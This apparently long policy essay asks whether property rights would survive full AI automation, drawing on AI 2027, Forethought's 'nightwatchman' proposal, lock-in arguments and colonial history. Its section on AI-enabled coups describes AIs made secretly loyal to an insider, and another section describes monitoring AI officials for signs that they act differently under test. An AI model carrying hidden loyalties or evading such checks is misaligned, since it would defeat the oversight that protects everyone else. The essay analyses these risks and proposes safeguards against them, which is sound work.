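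Alexander also thinks hardly anyone would take the risk, because an executive who does nothing becomes a trillionaire and one who tries may go to prison. A critic replies that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling everything within reach. The disagreement is partly about how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. Suppose an executive can either lawfully keep $1 trillion or attempt a coup that brings $100 trillion if it succeeds and leaves $1 million if it fails. Someone who values every dollar equally gains by trying if the chance of success is above 1%. Someone who values each tenfold increase equally gains by trying only if the chance is above 75%. The second attitude is probably closer to most people's, but even an executive who holds it would gain by trying once a superintelligence can provide a plan that works 99% of the time.

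### A company that acts together

The safety team and the shareholders would stop a chief executive who cheated them, but they might not stop a plan that made all of them richer at everyone else's expense. Publishing the specification doesn't rule this out, since companies have lied before when it was profitable. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes transparency rules for several kinds of information about AI developers, including their specifications, and notes that the law doesn't require companies to disclose the vast majority of this information.

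OpenAI has a four-person safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a model. Fortune (2025) reports that California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt its new business structure. The committee's power is useful if a company rushes an unsafe product to market, but it would be less useful against a group that wanted a loyal AI for itself, because that group might never release it.

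Of Alexander's three obstacles, this leaves the government. It could stop a company, but its leaders might prefer to share the power.

### The Oversight Committee

The AI Futures Project explored such a partnership in *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that preceded its Plan A. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds that its best AI has been lying, and the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to slow down. The President then shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Leaders of the other companies join the project in return for their support.

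The people in charge realize that whoever commands the AIs could command the world. Some of them fantasize about doing it and others fear that a colleague will. The specification is vague on the matter, though its chain of command seems to end with OpenBrain's leadership, so they set up a more formal arrangement. The Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and works by these rules:

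- The full committee has to approve any change to the specification.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the models, with help from staff and AI assistants, so nobody can get superintelligent advice on plotting against the others.

These rules make sense for people who don't trust one another, but they do much less for everyone outside the group. When a presidential election comes, the members argue over whether candidates may use the AI as a campaign adviser. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might go to the press. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The Vice President, the other candidate, replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

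In the scenario, the committee can't hold all the hard power indefinitely and leave democratic politics alone, so it must either hand over control or use the AIs to end democracy. A split committee might hand over control, because Congress still has real influence if the AIs don't all serve one faction. A larger group is also more likely to include people who care about outsiders. But some members may have committed crimes while gaining power, and would worry that superintelligent investigators could uncover those crimes if power spread. The AI might also be able to offer them a coup that was bloodless, very likely to succeed and democratic on the surface.

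Alexander recommends this scenario to readers who want more detail on how money could survive. One reader was confused, having read the committee as a new ruling class that pushes the shareholders aside. Alexander answered that a chief executive would need the cooperation of at least part of the existing system, including business leaders who may be among the largest shareholders. Such people have good reasons to keep money valuable. In the scenario, the stock market soars and billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest of them rank below the few people who control the AIs. This gives some support to the idea that money and large fortunes would survive, but the committee would have much less reason to care about a nurse with $50,000 in an index fund.

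The AI Futures Project did not recommend this ending and thinks its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is harsher, saying the ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". According to Axios, Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries, which would make it harder for 20 people in one room to decide everything.

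### How a controlling group would divide resources

A group that had won control would still have to agree on who gets what. One defender of the idea that people might own galaxies imagines a group whose members tell their AI to sabotage rival developers and keep governments from interfering. The members want different things from the universe, so they divide it among themselves. Each may do anything in their own region except break a few common rules, such as a ban on torture. The next generation of AIs enforces the borders and refuses any modification that would let an owner break the rules.

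This defender puts the chance that a superintelligence would not respect property rights at all at over 90%, and the chance of a division close to ownership as people now understand it at only about 1–2%. In that second case, the company's directors would feel accountable to shareholders and divide everything in proportion to their shareholdings.

One advantage of existing shareholdings as a point of agreement is that the figures are already written down, so nobody has to invent a formula or argue over who contributed most. But insiders would get far less by honouring them than by dividing everything among themselves. Suppose seven insiders together own 9% of a company, about what Anthropic's co-founders hold. A division by shareholdings would give them an average of 1.3% of everything, while an equal split among the seven would give each 14.3%, or 11 times as much. A sceptic calls it "a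 strange sort of altruism" for conspirators to choose a rule whose biggest winners may be outside the conspiracy.

That sceptic thinks an equal split among the conspirators is much more natural. The technical staff who change the AI may own very different amounts of stock, but each of them could expose the plan, so an engineer with little stock would have no reason to accept less than a founder.

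Members might instead bargain according to their power, and then the voting rule matters. Suppose five members start with 20% each and decide by majority. Any three can vote to take a third each. The two left with nothing can then offer one of those three 40% and keep 30% each. No division is stable, because some majority can always do better. If all five have to agree, each can veto any deal that makes them worse off, so the starting division tends to last.

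If the specification already told the AIs to uphold property law, the Oversight Committee's rule that every member must approve a change could help small shareholders, because one principled member could block it. If each of the 15 members had an independent 10% chance of refusing to cheat outsiders, the chance of at least one refusal would be 79%. However, the other 14 might remove that member from the committee.

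Simon Lermen doubts that a group would get as far as a division. He thinks the inner circle would have to be very small, or just one person, because otherwise somebody would quickly use the AI to get rid of the others. The defender answers that new AIs would enforce the agreement, but the members would still have to trust one another until those AIs were running. Shared logs would help during that period, provided the AI couldn't hide anything from them.

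### States that no longer need their people

Owners could also lose their protection slowly, without a conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues think governments would have strong reasons to stop depending on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A country that kept humans in charge of defence and administration could fall behind one that didn't. AI officials would also be cheaper and faster than human ones, and less likely to take bribes or build up their own power.

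Politicians would increasingly ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Laws might become so complicated that nobody could understand them without an AI. A government that could predict protests could prevent them. Companies that profited from replacing people would spend some of the money on political influence, and the resulting policies would bring them more money. Each change would make it easier for the state to take away further rights.

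Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People remain rich, perhaps because they own shares, but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, or lose basic freedoms to a state that regards them as a nuisance. The first could gradually turn into the second. Shareholders might collect dividends for decades under a government with no particular reason to protect them, and learn that they were unprotected only when the government wanted their money.

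*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, puts more of the blame on powerful people. It argues that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because the investment earns a return or because those people can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies give their engineers free meals and laundry because rivals would otherwise hire them away. After full automation, nobody would need to compete for engineers. Parents might still prefer a human teacher for their children, but the state would no longer profit from paying for the school.

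Drago and Laine suggest checking for the curse by looking at where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The curse would be starting if governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies as those two countries rely on oil.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters or a treaty could interrupt it, as they do in Plan A. By contrast, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the essays seem to assume AI progress stops when machines can do every job but are still not dangerous. If that reader is right, people might lose control to the AIs before states had time to neglect their citizens.

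### Evidence from countries that live on resources

Oil states are the main historical evidence for the slow route, and that evidence is more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and its child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

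Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want to stay in power and keep as much money as they can, so they build a welfare state only if they face a credible threat of revolt. If Oman's rulers were generous because they feared an uprising, a ruler with automated police would have less reason to be generous. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who gives in to such a threat can return to repression once the threat passes.

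Democracies seem to do better. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was already a democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that it is hard to say how far countries in a very different position could copy Norway.

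A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects to the contrast between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite enormous mineral wealth. The two countries differ in so many ways that the contrast can't prove good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better match, but they are only two countries. None of these comparisons shows directly whether rulers leave private property alone, and a government that neglects its schools might still protect shareholders. And all these states still need some human soldiers and officials.

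### Whether democracy could still commit a state to pay

Goldstein and Salib argue that Kulveit and colleagues misuse the comparison. In the original theory, by the economist Hazem Beblawi, the money has to come mainly from abroad, and only a few of the country's people help earn it. A government that taxed citizens who owned the AIs would depend on those citizens for its money. They could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

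This is a good argument for spreading ownership widely, because a state that depended on millions of owners would find it harder to ignore them. The argument is weaker if a few companies run most of the AIs, because the tax office could then collect from those companies directly, and a shareholder with 100 shares would have nothing to withhold. It also assumes that owners can shut down their factories, which they can do only if the AIs inside obey them and not the government.

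Goldstein and Salib think democracies might respond to their citizens even if ownership were concentrated. They draw on selectorate theory, in which a leader's policies depend on how many people the leader has to satisfy to stay in power. A leader with $1 trillion to spend could give 20 people $50 billion each, enough to buy almost anyone's loyalty. But 80 million voters would get only $12,500 each, so a leader who needs their support does better to spend the money on things everyone can use, such as roads and research. This incentive depends on votes deciding who leads. If a leader needed only the support of the 20 people on an Oversight Committee, the same theory would predict a government that served those 20.

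They add that if a single private company owned all the AI labour, a democratic majority could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. This might keep everyone fed, but it would break the property structure. Small shareholders, like the founders, would lose their shares and get in return a benefit that a later legislature could cut.

Their case for lasting redistribution comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who model democracy as a way for the rich to make a promise they can't go back on. Suppose a society earns 100 a year, and a revolution would permanently destroy 40 of it. The poor would take the remaining 60 if they won and get nothing if they lost. With an even chance of winning, they expect 30 a year from revolt. The rich would pay slightly more than 30 a year to prevent one. But if a revolt is possible in only one year out of five, the poor expect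 the rich to pay only in those years. That averages about 6 a year, so the poor revolt while they can. If the poor get the vote, they can set the tax themselves every year and no longer need to revolt.

Full automation could reduce the poor's chance of defeating the army to, say, 1%. They would then expect only 0.6 a year from revolt, and the rich could buy peace for almost nothing. A society without democracy would be unlikely to adopt it under those conditions. Goldstein and Salib reply that the threat of revolt might not disappear, since new technology could also give ordinary citizens cheap and powerful weapons. They add that AIs with their own goals and little money might want redistribution too, so leaders would have to bargain with them. Cheap weapons could protect the poor, but at the risk of letting a few people kill millions, and the prospect of AIs bargaining for redistribution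 is no help if they do exactly what their controllers want.

Countries that are already democratic are in a much better position, because taking the vote away requires either broad consent or a coup. Whether they keep their promises therefore depends largely on how difficult AI makes a coup.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

One reader remembers learning at age eight that the English had once deposed their king, and not understanding why he hadn't just ordered them to stop. Kings could be deposed because their soldiers could disobey. An army of AIs that always obeyed the person at the top would remove that check on the ruler's power.

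Researchers who study AI-enabled coups, including some at Forethought, describe several ways to use such obedience. A leader could replace officials and officers with loyal AIs until he no longer needed human cooperation. An insider could make AIs secretly loyal to him and have them pass that loyalty on to each new generation, including the models that run the government and the army. A president could act openly, claiming that the commander-in-chief should command the military's AIs. If developers had trained those AIs mainly to follow orders, the AIs might obey any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. Even without robots or soldiers, a politician with superintelligent advice could outmanoeuvre opponents without it.

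The proposed safeguards are meant to make sure that a coup would again need many people's help:

- Developers train AIs to follow the law, and test military AIs extensively to check that they refuse to help with a coup.
- In a real constitutional crisis, military AIs follow their best reading of the law, or stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers.
- AIs that do research refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of later models.
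- Developers publish the principles by which AIs give political advice, and share powerful abilities with many groups.
- The most dangerous abilities run only while many people, with AIs of their own, are watching.

Standing aside works only while there are enough human soldiers to decide the outcome, and after full automation there may not be. The first safeguard is weakest against a leader who changes the law first. *Liberty by Design* recommends assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. It warns that automating the armed forces and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on them would give leaders so much power that people might never be free again.

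Many insiders would have selfish reasons to support these measures, since an executive who can't be sure of winning a struggle for control would prefer that nobody could start one. But that motive only leads insiders to guard against one another. Small shareholders and people who own nothing need some checks that insiders don't control, such as a court that can order independent experts to inspect how a developer trained its models.

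## Whether enforcement by AIs could make the arrangement last

If owners kept their property through the period when a few insiders could still change what the AIs obey, it might become more secure than property has ever been. Human institutions decay because officials die, soldiers change sides, registers burn, and each generation reinterprets old laws. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove nearly all these sources of decay once it can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution run by such AIs could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

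This would be a lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations can hardly change it. The locked-in goals could be almost anything, from holding elections to honouring a particular religion, so a property structure is one possibility. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, but they do not claim that it is likely.

### How AIs could preserve a set of rules

The institution first needs to store its rules without losing anything. Suppose nine data centres each keep a copy of the property law and the register of owners. Once a year they compare copies and replace any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted during the year, the chance that a majority (at least five) do is about 1 in 82 million. The chance of this happening at least once in a million years is about 1.2%. With 21 copies, the chance of failure over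 a billion years is about 1 in 31 million.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the data centres have to be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy most of them. Comparing copies also can't correct mistakes in the original records. If someone forged a deed before the first copy was made, the system would preserve the forgery.

Even if the rules are stored exactly, cases will arise that their writers never imagined. Suppose the law says that shares pass to an owner's children, and an owner makes a digital copy of herself. The copy might count as a child, as the owner or as neither. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new moral dilemma, but the founders of a property structure could leave behind interpreters, either digital emulations of their own brains or AIs that had questioned them at length about hard cases.

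When a dispute arose, the institution would start fresh copies of the interpreters, tell them only the facts they needed, and ask what the rule meant. It would give different copies the facts in different orders and let them argue, so that the outcome didn't depend on how someone presented the case. The interpreters would act roughly like a supreme court whose first judges never retire. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could pick a safe but second-rate answer. A very cautious one might stop technological or philosophical progress altogether to avoid questions the copies couldn't settle, and its property law would then last because the society around it had stopped changing.

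AI officials would carry out the rulings. They wouldn't grow old, but this may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Loyalty matters more, since many governments have fallen when their own soldiers joined a coup or let it happen. An AI's goals might also drift as it learned, so the institution would regularly reset its officials to versions it had already tested. AIs that had learned less would supervise those that had learned more. Testers would put officials through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs that the officials were trying to work out whether a crisis was real.

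Finally, the institution has to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and argue that it could then afford to watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's. At that price, one AI guard for each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, six times a world output of $120 trillion. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper, the guards would cost 0.6% of that output. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival power.

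### What the argument needs

The argument depends on developers solving an easier version of the alignment problem. It is easier because the AIs would not need to be smarter than people, and because a dominant institution could ban faster, less reliable rivals, which would give it time for slow and expensive checks. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage and defence than about keeping the AIs' goals fixed. They give at least a 20% chance that a society could be stable for trillions of years, and name alien civilizations as the most likely thing to disrupt that stability. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AIs to rule instead.

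Owners need much less than this. A retired nurse wants her shares to be safe for the rest of her life. An institution could first make itself stable for a few decades and extend that later. The nurse has a strong reason to want stability, because a century's worth of wars and revolutions could happen within a few years if AIs think much faster than people.

Dominance is harder to assume. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had it, and they see no obvious path to it if AI arrives in liberal democracies. These societies promise that nobody will take power permanently, so it is unclear why many rival groups would agree to let an institution become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could build AIs that embody a compromise and give those AIs the power to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can already bind themselves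 for various lengths of time through contracts, elections and legislation, and may not want anything stronger.

People who live off their property might well want a stronger guarantee, because they couldn't go back to work if others broke the agreement. But governments control the armies, and a government that expects to keep its power has less reason to bind itself forever. It might accept a permanent rule only if it feared losing to someone else. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history.

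### Final authority for AIs, policy for people

Plan A, the scenario behind the citizen's dividend and the equal claims on space, would give AIs part of this role. Scott Alexander's introduction to it on Astral Codex Ten divides government into a "sovereignty layer", meaning final control over force, and a "policy layer". Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, the AIs take over the sovereignty layer. The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions, but the AIs that control the missiles refuse if someone attempts a coup or orders a nuclear launch for no reason.

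Alexander's reason is that the dangers left by then, such as war or a broken treaty, come from people misusing power, and fully aligned AIs would not want to take over policy as well. This is his own view, not the AI Futures Project's official one. The timing is flexible. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the scenario's creators would prefer a slower handover than the one they describe.

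This division would protect owners from a general who seized the stock exchange, but not from a legislature that voted to cancel their shares, because that is policy. Many cases would fall between the two. Suppose a court rules that a new tax is unlawful and the president sends robots to collect it anyway. If the AIs treat this as a policy dispute, they let the robots through. If they treat it as a small coup, they stop the robots and in effect enforce the court's ruling. To protect property, the AIs would need a rule for when an illegal order becomes an attack on the constitution.

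Someone also has to settle the rules before AIs can enforce them. One critic complains that Plan A explains how America and China could destroy each other's computing power but offers no procedure for resolving disagreements before they do. In the scenario, countries ban a method of training AI if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better proposals. That may be true of AI safety, but if countries set property rules by the same weighted vote, those whose citizens own almost nothing would have the least influence over who gets a claim.

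### An enforcer on every probe

The threat of a later penalty does little to deter theft between galaxies, because news travels too slowly. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a message from the Andromeda galaxy takes more than two million years. Even after the news arrived, those in distant galaxies might not bother to respond.

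Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that prevents violations on the spot. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that protects people and enforces contracts but provides no welfare. The nightwatchman would always be strong enough to overpower the colony it travelled with. Its powers would be as follows:

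- It stops colonists from taking other people's resources, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, or attempting anything that might destroy the universe.
- It lets no probe leave the colony without a nightwatchman of its own, and can stop colonists from burning up resources in a race for new territory.
- It inspects large factories and computers for signs that someone is preparing a forbidden act or trying to disable it.
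- It enforces contracts between distant colonies if both sides ask it to, and it might collect taxes for shared projects.
- It changes its rules when a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone, tells it to.

In everything else, it must let the colonists govern themselves.

Forethought wants the expected number of enforcement failures across the whole future to be far below one, because a single colony might be able to destroy everything. With 20 billion galaxies and a million settled star systems in each, a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure per system would still mean about 20,000 expected failures. Property rights could survive many more failures, since a theft in one system needn't affect others. Forethought accepts looser enforcement for lesser offences, such as dodging galactic taxes.

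One objection in the essay is that if all nightwatchmen have the same design, a single bug could disable or corrupt every one of them. With ten independent designs that each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%. Using several designs is better for protecting property, because a tenth of owners losing their protection is better than everyone losing it at once, but it is worse if one unprotected colony can destroy the universe.

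Some people would consider life under such surveillance less free, even if the nightwatchman rarely intervened. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but they would then stop preventing cruelty within each galaxy. It also says nobody should trust a present-day government with this kind of power. Forethought would probably oppose the idea altogether if engineers can't strongly guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

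Forethought calls the launch itself a lock-in event. A code too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, but people could evade a minimal code or rewrite one that was too easy to change. Forethought would delay the decision until people had thought carefully about it. The nightwatchmen would also be harder to update the farther away they were, because the expansion of space will eventually stop any message from reaching the farthest colonies. Those colonies would keep the last property law that reached them, even if everyone on Earth later agreed it was unjust.

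### The dilemma of amendment

If AIs enforce whatever the current law says, owners' security depends on how the law can be changed, because a legislature that can correct a bad property law can also pass a worse one. One reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* expects the rich to pay for laws that bring them still more property at everyone else's expense. On this view, wide ownership lasts only if people start out equal enough to keep blocking such laws.

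If nobody can amend the law, owners are protected, but mistakes in the law can't be corrected, and anyone the founders left out stays excluded. In the past, even supposedly permanent laws failed when officials stopped enforcing them, juries refused to convict, or crowds broke into the land office. AI enforcement would prevent these informal remedies as well as theft.

Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct errors is one of democracy's main advantages, and that it will matter more in a future nobody can predict. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people responsible, even if they don't know which property law is best. The losers of an election accept the result because they may win the next one, but people shut out by a permanent law don't have that reason to accept it.

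Trade could rearrange a bad initial distribution without any amendment. Forethought researchers worry that trade would stop if owners valued each extra galaxy as much as the last and didn't mind waiting, because one side could then gain only what the other lost. Goldstein and Salib answer that owners could still specialize. If one civilization worked on faster spacecraft and another on better computers, both could get more out of what they had. This is a fair reply for people who own something, but a person with no assets would have nothing to specialize in under full automation.

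Finnveden and colleagues describe a middle course, in which an institution resists all change except through processes it endorses, such as a democratic vote. The AIs would block a coup but carry out an amendment. This makes the voting rules as important as the property rules. Goldstein and Salib warn that if AIs could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create enough AI voters to form a majority. They would consider capping the AIs' total share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs reproduce, or excluding AIs that merely repeat their owners' views. Even a system designed to stay open to change would have to protect many of these rules from ordinary majorities.

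The right to amend also does little if voters can no longer change their minds. In a discussion of Plan A with the AI Futures Project, one commenter expects some religious believers to tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to prove their devotion. Owners could likewise tell their AIs to preserve their belief in the existing property law, and elections would then continue with their results fixed in advance.

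### People born after the division

Partly amendable designs are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose the founders give one equal share to everyone alive and nothing to anyone born later. Suppose also that nobody dies, the population grows by 1% a year, and parents keep their shares. After 70 years, half of all people own nothing, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.5.

Suppose an amendment needs a two-thirds supermajority and, for simplicity, everyone votes from birth. After 70 years, newcomers are half the electorate, so they need the support of a third of the founders. After about 110 years, they are two-thirds of the electorate and can pass any amendment alone, including one that takes every founder's share. A three-quarters rule postpones this to about year 139. A supermajority rule therefore lets founders block help for newcomers at first, but stops protecting owners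 once newcomers can meet the threshold alone. If votes went with shares instead of people, newcomers would never have a vote.

**Expiry dates.** If all shares expired every 30 years and the law then divided them again, a newcomer would wait 15 years on average. With returns of 20% a year, a founder who received a fixed income would lose only about 0.4% of its present value, because income 30 years away is worth little today. If the income grew by 16% a year, the loss would be about 36%. Either way, the founder would have to get a new share at each division or live on savings, and savings invested in other shares would expire too. The AIs would also need to know what to enforce if the voters hadn't agreed on a new division by the deadline. If the old shares continued, the founders would have a strong reason to prevent agreement.

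Plan A would allocate space in three equal rounds: now, in a century and in a millennium. This works well for someone born in year 70, who waits 30 years, but someone born in year 101 waits 899. The population would be 2.7 times as large by the second round, so each person's share would be 37% of a founder's first share. By the third round, the population would be about 21,000 times as large, and each person would get almost nothing.

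A reader of Forethought's nightwatchman essay suggests distributing resources in rounds, each raising everyone's holdings tenfold, and checking what goes wrong before starting the next. Everything distributed before the last round would be only a tenth of the total, so people could still correct most of the effects of an early mistake. But until then, whoever controlled the undistributed nine-tenths would have more power than all the owners together.

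**A share at birth.** The founders could instead entrench a rule that includes newcomers. Each year, the AIs would take 1/101 of every holding and divide it equally among the people born that year, who would make up 1/101 of the population, so each newcomer would get an average share. If wealth would otherwise grow by 16% a year, existing owners' wealth would still grow by almost 15%. This is less like expropriation than a later amendment would be, because every owner would know about the deduction from the start. An AI that stopped a legislature from cancelling existing shares would also protect the shares of people not yet born.

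This rule handles slow population growth well, but if people could copy themselves and the population doubled in a year, it would take half of every holding. The founders would therefore have to decide who counts as a person, and their preserved interpreters would apply that decision to minds the founders had never met. If the founders excluded digital minds and most people were later digital, the AIs enforcing that decision would prevent most of the population from owning anything.

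## What history shows about owners who lack power

No government has had enforcers who never age, take bribes or change sides, so nobody can check how well such enforcement works. People who argue about AI and property rely instead on cases in which owners had valuable property but little power to defend it. Some of those owners lost everything within a few years, while others kept their property for centuries even though a stronger party could have taken all of it.

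### The Aztecs and Spain

One critic of the property argument asks why the Spanish would not have taken the Aztecs' gold, given that the Aztecs had plenty of it and weaker weapons. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues more broadly that a small group can conquer a huge territory with only a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took Tenochtitlán, the capital of an empire of several million people, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies.

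Assadi replies that conquerors rarely take everything. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because the Spanish found it easier to govern through people everyone already obeyed. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought alongside Cortés, kept some of its land.

Moctezuma's daughter Tecuichpochtzin, whom the Spanish baptized as Isabel, shows how much a conquered owner could keep. In 1526 Cortés permanently granted her land in Tacuba and several other places, which by his count included 1,220 houses. *La casa y propiedad de un señor mexica* (Kalyuta, 2009) describes the lawsuit her husband began in 1546 to recover the rest of what she should have inherited. He had to sue for her because Spanish law treated Indigenous women as permanent minors. The court heard 29 witnesses, who were asked, among other things, about her right to the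 site of the viceroy's residence. Isabel died in 1550, six years before the verdict, and her dissatisfied heirs asked the Council of the Indies in Seville to review it.

Deccan Herald reports that her descendants received a pension for the use of their land until Mexico's government stopped it in 1934, and that it was worth $60,000 to $90,000 a year in today's money. Some sued to get it back and lost. The heirs of her half-brother Pedro also lived partly on royal grants until the end of Spanish rule, and argued for them by citing their ancestry and poverty.

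Four centuries is a remarkably long time for a conquered family's claim to last. But even the emperor's daughter received a grant of only 1,220 houses. If each held as many as ten people, the grant covered about 12,000 of the roughly 20 million people who lived in Mexico when the Spanish arrived, or less than 0.1%.

After the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, most people did worse, but gradually. At first the Spanish took over the Aztec tribute system and left villages most of their land, so villagers kept their titles but lost part of the income. Disease and famine then killed 70% to 90% of the population within a century. Sellars and Alix-Garcia argue in *Labor Scarcity, Land Tenure, and Historical Legacy* that this collapse let the colonial elite build up large estates. As tribute fell sharply, colonists wanted land of their own, and the government gave them land it called unoccupied. Where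 more people had survived, communities could fight these claims in court, and the cases were often long and expensive for the colonists.

From 1570 a titling programme in Mexico protected colonists who had already acquired land. When the Indigenous population recovered in the next century, communities found it hard to get the land back. By 1910, up to half of the rural population lived on large estates. Faithful enforcement of titles had made the earlier seizures permanent, which should worry anyone who hopes that AIs will uphold existing titles.

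Courts helped owners who lacked power when the judges were independent of the people who wanted the land. Galan's *Crown Versus Settler Colonialism* compares places on either side of colonial court boundaries in Mexico. Where the Crown's courts were stronger relative to the settlers, judges more often stopped settlers from dispossessing Indigenous communities, and land ownership stayed less unequal over the long run. Neighbouring places probably had similar soil and climate, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison also suggests that owners gain more from a distant judge with no stake in the land than from a local judge with social ties to the settlers.

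The Spanish wanted tribute and workers, which gave them a reason to keep their subjects alive that a superintelligence would lack. The estates took village land partly so that villagers would have to work for them to earn a living. AXRP includes a similar story about the Mongols, who considered killing the people of conquered China and turning their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. His argument would fail under full automation, because people would have no output to tax.

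Britain likewise left many Indian princes their lands and titles, and Assadi notes that some kept them until 1948. The princes joined independent India in return for yearly payments, which the new constitution guaranteed. In 1970 the Supreme Court stopped the government from withdrawing their recognition as princes, on which the payments depended. A year later Parliament amended the constitution and ended the payments. Few voters regretted this, but a legislature could use the same procedure to end a guarantee to small shareholders.

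### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited those who did it. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies. The British therefore had an enormous advantage when they settled there in 1803. He also says the British had no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with.

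He thinks AI will be different because the gap between AIs and people will start small, and both will already belong to the same property system by the time the gap widens. Filan points out that the gap could eventually become as large as it was in Tasmania, and the shared property system would then have to protect people by itself.

Historians would dispute part of Assadi's account. Colonists wanted the grassland for sheep, and in the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s they killed several hundred Tasmanians and lost more than 200 of their own people. But negotiation was possible. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the Tasmanians believed they had made an agreement. The government then sent about 200 Tasmanians to Flinders Island,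 where most died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically extinct apart from a small population of mixed descent, but about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in Australia's 2021 census.

The two groups also shared a legal system on paper. British officials regarded the Tasmanians as subjects of the Crown. Around 1830 they put up painted boards showing that a colonist who killed a Tasmanian would hang, and so would a Tasmanian who killed a colonist, but no colonist there was ever hanged for killing a Tasmanian.

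The Cherokees are a better test of whether sharing a legal system protects a weak owner. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of the land, so that the United States could get the rest. AXRP's guest describes this as a semi-coerced sale of land for tools and training. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson also said he would be glad to see influential Native Americans in debt to government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay what they owed.

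The Cherokees did almost everything this policy required. They farmed and, in 1827, adopted a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson did not make Georgia comply. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land, and in 1838 the army drove out the rest. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

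Assadi blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers out, and thinks the policy harmed the United States because other tribes had less reason to trust its offers. The war to remove the Seminoles from Florida, which lasted from 1835 to 1842 and cost tens of millions of dollars, is some evidence for this. But a policy that is bad for a group can still be very good for the members who push for it. Georgians got the Cherokees' land, while the whole country paid for the Seminole war.

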